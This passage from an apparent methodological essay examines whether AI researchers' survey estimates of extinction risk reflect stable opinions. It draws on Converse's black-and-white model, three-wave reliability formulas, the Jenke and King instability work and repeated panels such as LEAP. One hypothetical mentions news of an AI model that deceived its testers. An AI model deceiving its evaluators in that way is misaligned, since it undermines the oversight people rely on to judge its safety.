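Atanasov's team can measure accuracy because it asks about things with known rates. Luisa Rodriguez tried a question of this kind while interviewing Karger. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. When Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, and the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure helped because she knew something about how the two risks compare. People have little knowledge that connects extinction to the risks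 on the list, so they may just copy a number from it.

### Round numbers

Surveys that ask for percentages get a lot of 5s, 10s and 50s and very few 7s, which is called *heaping*. All the medians in the table of dates except the 2% are round numbers too. Heaping doesn't necessarily mean people are guessing, because a researcher who has studied AI risk for years and thinks it is somewhere around 5% will also type 5 rather than 4.7.

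Precise numbers can carry information when people are skilled at producing them. *Value of Precision* (2017), a study of forecasts about world politics, concludes that adding numerical probabilities to verbal descriptions of uncertainty is worthwhile, even in such a complicated field. But those forecasters worked on questions that events would settle, whereas nobody can practise forecasting human extinction by checking predictions against outcomes.

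Whether the heaps survive a change of format matters more. The most common answers are 1, 5 and 10 in percentages, but are likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million in the "1 in X" format. A researcher who really thinks the risk is about 5% can easily write "1 in 20", while one who only wanted a modest round number probably won't. If the heap at 5% becomes a heap at 1 in 20, that is good evidence that the researchers hold real opinions. If the answers scatter to numbers like 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, the heap was mostly a product of the percentage scale.

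Some people who answer 50% mean that they have no idea. Their answers raise both the mean and the share of researchers who give at least 10%. Suppose 47 of 100 respondents give at least 10%, but five of them typed 50 and meant "no idea". Without those five, the share falls to 42 out of 95, or 44%. A survey can correct for this by asking everyone who types 50 whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or can't say.

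### Asking for the range behind the number

The economist Charles Manski and his co-authors have worked out how to treat a round number as a range. In the direct method, the interviewer asks whether the percentage a person gave was exact or rounded and, if it was rounded, what range they had in mind.

Manski and Francesca Molinari also devised a method for surveys that are already finished, which infers how coarsely each person rounds from their other answers. If all of someone's answers are 0, 50 or 100, a 50 could mean anything from 25 to 75. If they are all multiples of 10, a 10 probably means something between 5 and 15. If they include numbers such as 3 and 62, a 5 probably means something close to 5. This would work on ESPAI, because the respondents who answered the timing questions in probabilities each typed a dozen or more. A 5% is more exact from someone who also typed 3, 12 and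 85 than from someone who typed only 5, 50 and 95.

A researcher's answer can change between surveys because she has a range in mind, not a single number. Suppose a robotics researcher believes the risk of existential catastrophe from AI is between 1% and 20%. She thinks anything lower would be overconfident, given how little anyone understands these systems, and anything higher would be alarmist. On Monday a survey asks her for one number, and she types 5 because she wants something towards the low end. On Thursday another survey asks the same question, and she types 10 because she has just read about a model that deceived its testers.

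Her estimate doubled in the three days between the surveys, but she hadn't changed her mind. If both surveys had also asked for her range, she would have given 1% to 20% each time, which includes both answers. The news about the deceptive model affected which number she picked, but it wasn't important enough to change what she thought possible.

The range also shows when imprecision doesn't explain a difference between her answers. Her range in the other format is 1 in 100 to 1 in 5. If she saw Karger's list and answered 1 in 40, her answer would fall within that range. An answer of 1 in 30 million would be far outside it, and she must then have improvised either the range or the new answer.

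Ranges also matter for a survey's overall results. Suppose 100 researchers all share her range, and 55 of them answer 5% while 45 answer 10%. The median is 5%. If ten of the 55 answer 10% the next year, the median jumps to 10%, and newspapers will report that concern has doubled, although nobody's belief has changed. A survey that collects ranges can instead report how many people put the risk at 10% or more throughout their range, and how many only allow that it could be that high. The robotics researcher counts only towards the second figure.

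People can improvise ranges as well as single numbers. Someone who has just typed 5 may give "2 to 10" to justify it. Researchers could check for this by asking a random half of the sample for the range before the number. If people who give the number first report much narrower ranges, they are probably building the range around it.

### Which versions to try, and in what order

The order of the questions matters because a researcher who has read that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 may be influenced by that figure when she gives later percentages. So a survey should begin with the plainest version and leave examples and comparisons until later, except for people randomly assigned to see them from the start.

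1. **Vary a phrase that makes no difference.** Random halves see "go extinct" or "be wiped out", a pair that *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* used with members of the public. Everything else stays the same.
2. **Vary the scale and the examples separately.** Some people answer in percentages and others as "1 in X". Within each of these groups, a third see no examples, a third see only fairly common events (down to 1 in 100), and a third see events as rare as 1 in 10 million. These six versions separate the changes that Karger's team made together.
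3. **Ask what the number means.** Everyone then reports whether the figure was exact and what range lay behind it, and people who answered 50% report whether they meant an even chance.
4. **Ask a narrower question later on.** After some unrelated questions, the same people estimate the risk within 100 years, which shouldn't be higher than their first answer.
5. **Repeat the main question at the end.** Half the sample answers in the other format and half in the original one. Anyone whose answers conflict sees both and explains which is closer to what they believe.

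The last step includes the control group that Karger's team lacked, people who answer twice in the same format. If their answers also change, switching formats can't fully explain the changes in the other group.

| Change | If answers barely move | If answers move a lot |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase with the same meaning | Compatible with opinions, but also with a shared habit of typing 5 | Many people improvised, or had mixed feelings that the phrase tipped one way |
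| A limit of 100 years | People ignored the limit, or expect any catastrophe within a century | A lower answer suggests that they considered the question, and a higher one is a contradiction |
| Percentages or "1 in X", without examples | Many people hold a rough number | The scale supplied the number |
| Rare events as examples | The number is robust | If answers follow the rarest event on the list, people think the risk is tiny but have no number |
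| The same question in the other format | Good evidence of an opinion, unless people simply converted their first answer | If both answers fit the person's range, the opinion is real but imprecise. If not, at least one answer was improvised |

Researchers who fail the tests with numbers may still be able to rank risks. Someone who can't choose between 5% and 1 in a million may be quite sure that AI is more likely to destroy humanity than an asteroid, but less likely than a nuclear war. A survey can ask respondents to rank the three without asking for probabilities, and reverse the order in which they are listed for half the sample. If the order doesn't affect the rankings, these researchers have opinions about AI risk, but publishing those opinions as percentages would be a mistake.

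## Asking the same people again, and separating random answers from error and real change

All the tests so far fit into a single sitting. If a researcher gives matching answers to two versions of a question within half an hour, that shows only that her view is stable for that long. To find out whether it lasts longer, someone has to ask her again weeks or months later and record her answers each time.

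If a researcher gives a different answer the second time, she may have made up a number both times, reported a steady opinion inaccurately, or changed her mind. Political scientists have argued for sixty years about how to separate these causes, mostly using questions about taxes, schools and foreign aid. The same problem and the same arithmetic would apply to a panel of AI researchers.

### Converse's panel

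The University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) used their answers to test a charitable explanation of why people's views on different issues were only weakly related. Perhaps each person had their own logic for combining them. If so, each person's answers should have stayed much the same across the interviews.

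On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side when asked again two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by coin toss. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times. He based this on their votes because he had no repeat survey of politicians.

People's loyalty to a political party was far more stable than their view on any policy. Among policies, answers were steadiest on school desegregation and fair treatment for black Americans in jobs and housing, and least steady on whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Converse suspected that most people had never thought about this last question before the interview and wouldn't think about it again until the next one.

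He also noticed that a person's answer in 1956 predicted the 1960 answer just as well as the 1958 answer did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the changes should have built up, leaving their answers less alike after four years than after two.

### The black-and-white model

Converse argued that only two simple processes could produce this pattern. In one, people would remember their last answer and deliberately choose the opposite every two years, which he dismissed as nonsense. The other is his *black-and-white model*, in which some people have firm opinions that never change and everybody else answers at random each time.

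The model gives an estimate of how many people have no opinion. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a share R of people choose between them by tossing a coin. Half of those people will switch answers the next time they are asked. Nobody else switches, so R is twice the share who switch. If 20% of a panel switch, R is 40%, and if 35% switch, as on Converse's typical question, R is 70%.

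After three waves, a quarter of coin-tossers will have given the same answer every time by luck (1/2 × 1/2). If R, the share of coin-tossers, is 40%, then 70 people in every 100 will seem to have a firm opinion, but only 60 do. We can't identify the other ten, but Converse pointed out that we can estimate how many there are.

Smith (1981) explains in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute, that the model also predicts different turnover in the third wave for people who changed sides between the first two interviews and people who didn't. If R is 40%, 20 people in 100 changed sides. They must all be coin-tossers, so half of them should change sides again by the third interview. The other 80 consist of 60 people with firm opinions and 20 coin-tossers who happened to give the same answer twice, ten of whom should now switch. So turnover in the third wave should be 50% among those who switched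 before and 12.5% among those who didn't.

Converse first tested the question about power and housing because he thought it was the most likely to fit the model. People with a worked-out view of government and business would probably keep it, little had happened in those four years to change it, and the question was remote from most people's lives. The model fitted this question almost perfectly and the others less well, which he attributed to a small "third force" of people who had really changed their minds. He admitted that no strict mathematical test could confirm this, and that he was relying on how well the model fitted that one question.

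He called the people with real opinions on an issue its *issue public*. He estimated that the issue public for power and housing was less than 20% of the electorate. The equivalent figure for AI would be the share of researchers who have real opinions about existential risk, and a panel is the most direct way to estimate it.

### Blaming the questions

Other researchers looked at the same panel and blamed the questionnaire. Achen concluded in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions and answer categories accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. John Pierce and Douglas Rose had argued a year earlier that people have steady attitudes but their answers vary around them, partly because of passing moods and partly because survey scales are too crude to record feelings precisely. Robert Erikson reanalysed the data in 1979 and rejected a literal reading of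 the black-and-white model. Smith notes that all of them agreed with Converse that few people had really changed their minds.

Converse had three replies to critics who blamed the questions for unstable answers. First, the questions were about matters that politicians argued over, so people who couldn't answer them consistently probably couldn't follow the argument either. Second, it made little sense to call a question unreliable if it worked perfectly for one group and not at all for another. Third, people who had brought up a subject themselves in the open-ended parts of the interview gave much steadier answers to the standard questions on that subject, nearly as steady as party loyalty.

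The third reply is the best, because these people had answered the same vague questions as everybody else. It doesn't quite settle the matter, since people who care about a subject may read a vague question the same way every time, and Converse had only small groups of them. But anyone with a panel of AI researchers could run the same check. Researchers who mention extinction in reply to an open question, before any closed question brings it up, should give steady probabilities if the closed question is decent. If their answers change as much as everyone else's, the question is probably at fault.

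Later evidence suggests that both sides were partly right. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick (1991) estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five American panels, including Converse's. Reliability rose steadily with schooling, as expected if respondents cause some of the unreliability. The form of the question seemed to matter too. Seven-point scales with a verbal label on every point had an average reliability of 0.78, while those with labels only at the two ends averaged 0.57. This comparison used only 13 scales on different topics, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

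### What three waves can measure

Zaller and Feldman point out that two interviews are not enough to separate real change from random fluctuation. A third interview makes this possible, given some assumptions. The sociologist David Heise published the standard method in 1969, and Alwin and Krosnick used it for their estimates.

Let r12 be the correlation between people's answers in waves 1 and 2, and define r23 and r13 in the same way. Call the reliability of the question q, and let s12 and s23 be the correlations between people's true opinions from one wave to the next. The method assumes that reliability is the same in every wave, that errors in one wave are unrelated to errors in another, and that people's opinions in wave 1 affect those in wave 3 only through wave 2. Then:

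- r12 = q × s12
- r23 = q × s23
- r13 = q × s12 × s23

Error lowers each correlation by the same factor, q, however far apart the waves are. Real change accumulates, so it lowers r13 more than the other two. If we multiply the first two equations together and divide by the third, everything cancels except q:

**reliability = r12 × r23 / r13**

Dividing r13 by q then gives the stability of true opinions from the first wave to the last:

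**stability = r13² / (r12 × r23)**

Suppose the correlations are 0.60 between waves 1 and 2, 0.60 between waves 2 and 3, and 0.54 between waves 1 and 3. Reliability is 0.36/0.54, or 0.67, and stability is 0.2916/0.36, or 0.81. So about a third of the variation in any one wave is noise, and true opinions shifted somewhat between waves 1 and 3.

These estimates are imprecise in small panels. With 200 people, chance could easily turn a correlation of 0.60 into 0.54, so a stability of 0.81 would be hard to distinguish from no change. If r13 came out at 0.64, the formula would give an impossible stability of 1.14.

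The greater difficulty is what the method counts as error. In Converse's panel, answers correlated about as highly across four years as across two. If all three correlations between waves are 0.60, the method gives a reliability of 0.60 and a stability of exactly 1. Taken at face value, this means that nobody's opinion changed and the questions were poor, which is close to Achen's conclusion.

But the black-and-white model produces the same three correlations. Suppose 40% of people toss coins, 60% have fixed opinions, and answers split evenly between the two sides. The coin-tossers' answers are unrelated from wave to wave and the others' never change, so the correlation between any two waves is 0.60. The formula's reliability estimate is then the share of people who have an opinion. Freeder and colleagues avoid measurement-error models because these attribute noise from any source to measurement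 error.

### Why a fourth wave helps

The two sides could argue for so long partly because three waves may not be enough to distinguish their explanations, even when researchers look at every sequence of answers. Suppose answers to a two-choice question split evenly and nobody really changes their mind. In one population, 40% of people answer by tossing a coin and the rest always give the same answer. In the other, everyone has a firm opinion, but each answer has an 11.3% chance of being wrong. In the second population, a person's answers in two waves differ if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.113 × 0.887 = 20% of the time. Turnover is also 20% in the first population, because half of the coin tossers switch answers between waves.

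The three-wave sequences match too. In both populations, 70% of people give the same answer three times. Another 10% give a different answer only in the first wave, 10% only in the second, and 10% only in the third. The test Smith describes can't separate the populations either. In both, half of the people who changed sides between the first two waves change again, compared with 12.5% of those who didn't. Converse's successful prediction would also have come true if everybody had an opinion and sometimes gave the wrong answer.

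An uneven split would help us tell the two populations apart only if we knew how the people without opinions chose their answers. If they tossed a fair coin, the two populations would produce different sequences of answers. But people who improvise may favour one side, and then the black-and-white model can be adjusted to match the other population again.

The populations' answer sequences differ once a fourth wave is added. The table also includes a mixed population, in which 20% toss coins and everyone else has a 6.7% chance of giving the wrong answer. It has the same 20% turnover and three-wave sequences as the others.

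| Four answers from the same person | 40% toss coins, the rest never change | 20% toss coins, the rest err 6.7% of the time | Nobody tosses coins, everyone errs 11.3% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 65% | 63% | 62% |
| One different from the other three | 20% | 28% | 32% |
| Two of each | 15% | 9% | 6% |

People who answer by tossing a coin often split two and two, because 6 of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses do. People with a firm opinion do so only if they give the wrong answer exactly twice, which is rare. In a panel of 200 people, we would expect 30 to split evenly in the first population and 12 in the last, and chance is unlikely to hide that difference. The mixed population would be harder to tell from either of the others.

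A fourth wave can distinguish a few people with no opinion from many people who are slightly unsteady, but it can't show whether measurement error or ambivalence makes someone with a steady tendency sometimes depart from it. Someone with an 11.3% chance of giving a wrong answer produces the same data as someone who has 88.7% of their considerations on one side and answers according to the first one that comes to mind.

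### Averaging several questions

Researchers can also ask several questions on the same subject and average the answers, instead of adding waves. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder did this in 2008 with existing American panels. Random errors on different questions tend to cancel, so if answers change because the questions are bad, the average should be much steadier than any one answer. It was, and they concluded that most people have stable opinions, at least on broad areas of policy such as the economy.

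Freeder and colleagues reproduced this effect in the 1972 to 1976 panel. The correlation between people's views in those two years was 0.43 for a single economic question and 0.61 for an average of four. But they object that averaging reduces every kind of noise, including noise from people who have no opinion.

The black-and-white model shows how misleading averaging answers can be. Suppose 40% of a panel toss a coin for each question in each wave, and the other 60% always take the same side, half of them for and half against. With one question, the correlation between waves is 0.60. With ten questions, the coin-tossers' averages fall near the middle, while the others' averages stay at the two extremes. The correlation rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4/10), or 0.94. The panel looks almost perfectly consistent, although 40% of its members still have no opinion on any of the questions.

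Freeder and colleagues found that averaging answers across questions mostly helped people who already knew something. They compared people by general political knowledge in a 1990s panel with 25 economic questions. In the top fifth, the correlation over time rose from 0.49 for one question to 0.86 for all 25. In the bottom fifth, it rose from 0.22 to 0.52, so these people's averages were still quite unstable. One question about party loyalty is as stable as a 25-question scale, so a good single question can do as well as a long list.

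For AI researchers, it would make sense to ask about several related risks, such as loss of control and permanent disempowerment, and compare each person's average answer across waves. But the result is worth reporting only if it is split between people who know the arguments and people who don't, because a high correlation for the whole sample could hide a large group in the middle who were guessing.

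### Who changes their answers

Converse's model divides people into those who keep their opinions and those who keep changing them unstably. *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* (Hill and Kriesi, 2001) adds a third group, people who change their minds for good reason. It uses answers that Swiss citizens gave at four points over nearly two years about measures to reduce pollution. Separating steady, erratic and slightly unsteady people mathematically requires four waves of answers.

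Hill and Kriesi conclude that members of the unstable group behaved more like people who are torn, in Zaller's sense, than like people answering at random, as Converse had thought they were. The results are also evidence against the idea that bad questions cause most of the instability. Ordinary people had probably heard arguments for both sides of this subject, such as clean air against the cost of driving, so ambivalence is unsurprising. A researcher who has never considered extinction has fewer arguments to be torn between, so Converse's account may describe her better.

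Freeder and his co-authors estimated in two steps that 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many issues. First, they counted people who knew where the parties or candidates stood well enough to belong to a group with fairly stable answers, meaning a correlation of at least 0.70. That was roughly 25% to 50% of the public, depending on the panel. Then they removed people who disagreed with their own party, since these people's views on most issues fluctuated a great deal. About 70% to 80% of informed people agreed with their party on any given issue, which lowers the range to about 20% to 40%.

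That range doesn't apply to AI researchers, who have no parties to follow, but the comparison between informed and uninformed people does. If answers are steady among researchers who can explain the arguments for and against existential risk but erratic among those who can't, vague wording can't be the main cause of the erratic answers.

### How much turnover is normal

Even people who have opinions change their answers, so researchers need to know how much change to expect. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) estimate that such people change about a quarter of their answers to two-choice questions. They blame neither respondents for lacking preferences nor researchers for using flawed measures.

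Jenke and King worked with 59 surveys. In most, respondents chose between two imaginary political candidates, each described by a list of characteristics. After a few similar questions, the first pair appeared again. Nothing relevant could have changed in those few minutes, and in an earlier study of the same design, none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question. Across 53 of the surveys, an average of 23% of people switched their choice. Jenke and King also used data from a 1948 panel of voters in Elmira, New York, and estimated that between 11% and 33% had changed their reported vote choice within a month.

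On Converse's model, a turnover of 23% would mean that 46% of people had no preference. On Achen's, it would mean that each person gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. Jenke and King tested Achen's explanation by rewriting four questions from a national election survey to follow current best practice. Turnover rose slightly on two and fell slightly on the other two, and none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance. Putting the same prompt before both appearances of a question made no real difference either, which counts against the theory that answers vary with whatever the preceding question brings to mind.

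They attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people make decisions. To test this, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote in four contests. The best policy is to choose A every time, but 45% of respondents mixed their votes. Across eight experiments like this, an average of about half did so. Many people seem to match their choices to the odds, so someone who is 75% sure of A picks A about three times in four. In two separate interviews, that person would give different answers 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time without having changed her mind.

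This is a serious challenge to anyone who converts turnover directly into a share of people without opinions, but it doesn't show nonattitudes are rare. Nobody has an existing opinion about an imaginary candidate, so everyone in these surveys had to work out a preference on the spot. Jenke and King argue that people have genuine preferences on major political issues, but they rely mostly on other people's research, and existential risk from AI may not be an issue of that kind for most researchers.

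The conclusion that questions aren't to blame is also too strong. Turnover was almost zero when Jenke and King asked people their gender, and 53% when they asked for a position on a seven-point scale of environmental regulation, which takes several long sentences to explain. Part of that gap arises because seven options leave more room to differ than two or three. But Jenke and King also advise researchers to write simpler questions to reduce instability. They would say that hard questions bring out human randomness, and Achen would have said that the questions were vague, but the two explanations differ little in practice.

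Some of the randomness was avoidable. When respondents had only two seconds to decide, about half switched, as would be expected if they answered at random. Turnover fell to about 22% among people who took ten seconds, and taking longer didn't reduce it further. People who said they had been very preoccupied with their own worries before the survey were 13 percentage points more likely to switch than those who hadn't been preoccupied at all. A researcher who fills in a questionnaire between two meetings might give unstable answers just because they are rushed or preoccupied.

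A panel of AI researchers should therefore include some questions on which they certainly have opinions, in the same format as the extinction question. Suppose 15% change sides on whether conference reviewing is in good shape, and 35% change sides on whether the risk of extinction is at least 10%. The 15% is a rough measure of how often these researchers change their answers on familiar subjects, and the extinction question adds another 20 points. If the figures were 15% and 18%, most of the turnover on extinction would probably be ordinary noise, but Converse's R/2 rule would imply that 36% of researchers had no opinion about it.

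### When the answer is a percentage

Almost all of this work concerns questions with a few fixed answers, while ESPAI asks for a number from 0 to 100. One way to apply the work to ESPAI is to choose a dividing line, such as 10%, and count how many people cross it. On the general extinction question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, so that line splits the sample almost evenly.

The R/2 rule assumes that people without opinions are equally likely to land on either side of the line. If they land above it with probability b, turnover is R × 2b(1 − b). Suppose R is 40%. If people without opinions type 10 or more half the time, 20% of the panel will cross the line. If they do so only one time in five, 12.8% will cross. If they all type 5 every time, nobody will cross, and the panel will look as though everyone has a firm opinion. Smith raised a similar problem with Converse's model, since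 people's guesses about invented laws could be fairly consistent over time.

High turnover can also overstate how unstable opinions are, because someone whose range includes the dividing line can give answers on either side of it without contradicting herself. A panel should therefore ask for a range as well as a single number in every wave, and count a change as instability only if the new answer falls outside the first range. Low turnover should count as evidence of real opinions mainly among people who also pass the tests of prior thought and knowledge, since others may repeat an answer like 5% only because it comes to mind easily.

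### How long to wait

The interval between asking a question and repeating it has to be long enough for people to forget their first answer and short enough for their opinions to stay the same. Jenke and King note that these requirements conflict. They avoided the problem by repeating the question within minutes, which works for imaginary candidates because their lists of characteristics look much alike. A researcher who has just estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity is much more likely to remember her number, and may repeat it to avoid looking foolish.

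Memory seems to make answers look more reliable than they are. Alwin and Krosnick found an average reliability of 0.72 in panels that re-interviewed people over about two months in all, 0.69 when the interviews were four months apart, and 0.51 when they were two years apart. The surveys covered different topics, but reliability also fell for questions about policy alone, from 0.73 to 0.61 and then to between 0.46 and 0.49. Heise's method already removes lasting changes of opinion, so these shouldn't explain the decline. Alwin and Krosnick think people in the shorter panels partly remembered what they had said. Moods that last for weeks could have the same effect, since they would look like opinions over two months and like noise over two years.

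The longer the gap between surveys, the more people will have really changed their minds. Suppose that answers to a two-choice question have an 11.3% error rate, so 20% of people appear to switch even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose also that 2% of researchers change sides each month. Those who have changed will give a different answer 80% of the time, and the rest will do so 20% of the time. After one month, turnover is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2, or about 21%. After a year, if nobody changes back, 24% will have changed sides and turnover will be about 34%. Applying the R/2 rule to the one-year turnover would lead to the wrong conclusion that 68% of researchers had no opinion.

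Opinions about AI probably change faster than opinions about housing policy, so two years is too long. One to three months seems a reasonable compromise, though nobody has established the best interval for this question. It would be safer to ask a random half of the panel again after one month and the other half after six. If the same share of each half changes its answers, most of the changes are noise. If the share is much higher after six months, people have either changed their minds or forgotten their first answers. Asking people why their answers changed would help to separate these two explanations, because someone who has learned something new can usually say what it was.

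Longer panels also lose people. In 1973 the General Social Survey tried to re-interview 315 people twice within about three months, and only 195 (62%) completed all three interviews. If the people who drop out mostly have no view on the subject, the remaining panel's answers will look more stable than the original sample's would have. Jenke and King's estimate for Elmira runs from 11% to 33% because they allowed for what the missing people might have said, and a panel study of AI researchers should report a similar range.

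Finally, taking part in a panel can give people opinions. A researcher who improvised her first answer may spend the next month noticing articles about AI risk, talk to a colleague about the survey, and return with a view she didn't have before. Her second and third answers may then be stable. To detect this, a survey can put the same question to a fresh random sample at the time of the second wave. If the fresh sample answers much like the first wave did but the panel's answers have changed, the first questionnaire probably changed the panel members' views.

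## What repeated questioning of AI experts has shown

AI Impacts has asked researchers about existential risk since 2016, but it has not published data showing how the same people's answers changed between surveys. Its median could therefore have stayed at 5% even if every researcher had changed their answer.

| Researcher | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Amira | 1% | 10% |
| Bram | 2% | 1% |
| Chloe | 5% | 40% |
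| Deng | 10% | 5% |
| Elif | 40% | 2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 40% | 40% |

All five gave a different answer the second time, and three of the answers changed by a factor of eight or more. Elif went from the most worried of the five to the second least worried. The last three rows show none of these changes. The real surveys provide even less information about individuals, because at least 2,040 of the 2,778 people who answered in 2023 hadn't answered in 2022.

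Grace and colleagues report that between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 surveys, the group's forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and its date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier. But the median for "extremely bad" outcomes didn't change, and neither did the medians on three questions about an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems that do research rapidly speed up technological progress. All but one of these medians were also the same in 2016. The medians are round numbers such as 10%, 20% and 80%. When many people choose the same round number, the median can stay the same even if individuals change their answers.

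### The researchers who answered in 2016 and 2019

In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues re-contacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey, and 84 (24%) replied (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The team could compare 49 people's forecasts of when HLMI would arrive, each given in the same format both times. As far as the team knew, nobody had re-contacted a set of AI forecasters before.

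Among the 49 panel members, the forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. In the much larger samples of 2016 and 2019, made up mostly of different people, it moved only from 2058 to 2060. With so few people in the panel, chance would produce a shift as large as theirs about one time in ten, so these results don't establish that the totals hid a change of mind.

Another reason for caution is that 27 of the 49 people had answered in years and 22 in probabilities, the two formats that ESPAI uses.

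| Median answer | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

Someone who expected HLMI in 2063 and didn't change their mind would have answered "47 years" in 2016 and about 44 in 2019. The median answer in 2019 was 40 years, slightly sooner. In the other format, someone whose view hadn't changed should have given slightly higher probabilities in 2019, because each deadline was three years later. Instead, the probabilities fell by about half, a drop that would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Both groups had seen the same three years of AI news, so a real change of mind across the field should have shown up in both formats. Part of the 14-year shift probably came from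 the format or from chance.

The panel also did not represent the original sample well. Of those who replied, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. Researchers educated in Asia generally expect HLMI sooner.

### A rough figure for consistency

Zhang's team also repeated the 2016 question about the long-run effects of HLMI, and 68 people answered it in both years. The worst of the question's five outcomes is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Their answers are the only known pairs from ordinary AI researchers to a question that mentions extinction, but they weren't published. Zhang's team combined each person's five percentages into one score, weighting the points for each outcome by its probability. "Extremely good" was worth 2 points, "on balance good" 1, neutral 0, "on balance bad" −1 and "extremely bad" −2. The average score was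 0.478 in 2016 and 0.472 in 2019.

Like the medians, the average could have stayed put while individuals moved. But the published *standard errors*, which measure how far chance is likely to throw off an average, make it possible to estimate how well people's two scores matched. The standard error of the 2016 average was 0.086, and that of the average change was 0.092. If scores were equally spread out in both years and correlated at r, the variance of the change is 2 × (1 − r) times the variance of the scores. The same 68 people lie behind both figures, so the sample size cancels out:

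2 × (1 − r) = (0.092 / 0.086)² = 1.14

That gives r = 0.43, though with 68 people the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 0.6. Freeder and his colleagues found the same correlation when ordinary Americans answered a single economic question four years apart. On this evidence, AI researchers were about as consistent about the long-run effects of AI as the American public was about economic policy.

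Taken literally, Converse's black-and-white model implies that 57% of the panel had no opinion. That is probably an overestimate, because some people surely changed their minds between 2016 and 2019. Still, a correlation this low would be surprising if most researchers had settled views that the survey recorded accurately.

The score is also a poor measure of what people thought about extinction in particular. Suppose a researcher gives 25% to "extremely good", 30% to "on balance good", 25% to neutral, 15% to "on balance bad" and 5% to "extremely bad". Her score is 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.10, or 0.55. Three years later she gives 35%, 30%, 5%, 15% and 15%. Her score is still 0.55, although her probability of an extremely bad outcome has tripled.

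### Experts who forecast AI every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the "1 in X" experiment, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. Every month, it surveys the same panel of computer scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. LEAP is the largest source of repeated forecasts from AI experts, but each survey in its first nine months asked new questions.

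The first repeat came in the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The question was how important AI will be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's scale. On this scale, credit cards are a level 7 technology ("of the decade"), electricity is level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture is level 9, and the rise of humans is level 10. Panel members gave a probability for each level, from which the institute calculated each person's average expected level.

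Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. These larger rises and falls mostly cancelled out in the averages.

The 74% figure doesn't by itself show that opinions were stable, because a whole level is a generous allowance. How much it shows depends on how far apart people were to begin with. If their expected levels had a standard deviation of 0.6 (a measure of the typical distance from the average), two unrelated sets of answers would be within one level of each other about three-quarters of the time. If the standard deviation was 1, unrelated answers would be that close only about half the time, and 74% would imply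 a correlation of about 0.6. A published correlation between the two sets of answers would settle this.

Some of the movement was probably good forecasting. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so anyone following this closely had reason to revise an estimate from the previous summer. Why 11% moved the other way is less clear, but panel members explain their forecasts in writing, so the institute could check whether those people gave a reason for becoming less impressed.

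LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), offers a clue to how much an expert's honest answers might differ from one wave to the next. It attributes roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and roughly half to disagreement between experts. If every expert kept the same range of beliefs but reported a number drawn at random from it each time, answers in two waves would correlate at about 0.5, because only the lasting differences between experts would carry over. If they all reported the middle of their range instead, the correlation would be 1.

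The estimate of 0.43 for the 2016–2019 panel isn't far below 0.5, so its members may have held real but very imprecise opinions. A low correlation alone can't prove that they had none. But the comparison is loose, because LEAP's questions are mostly about things that will visibly happen or not.

The repeated question also does not concern existential risk, because a level 10 technology could be wonderful or fatal. LEAP's members have agreed to think about the future of AI every month, so they should give steadier answers than researchers who respond to an emailed AI Impacts survey.

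### Opinions under argument

Another way to test an opinion is to argue with the person who holds it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested opinions this way on a large scale in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, the experts and superforecasters deliberated in four stages over four months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write persuasive reasons for their forecasts.

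In the published forecasts, the experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. This gap is some evidence that many participants had real opinions, because people who had made up their numbers should have moved easily towards the figures they kept hearing. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a gap between two medians can persist while the people on each side change places, as in the table of five researchers. The better measure is how far each forecaster moved between the first stage and the last. The volunteers were also hardly typical of AI researchers.

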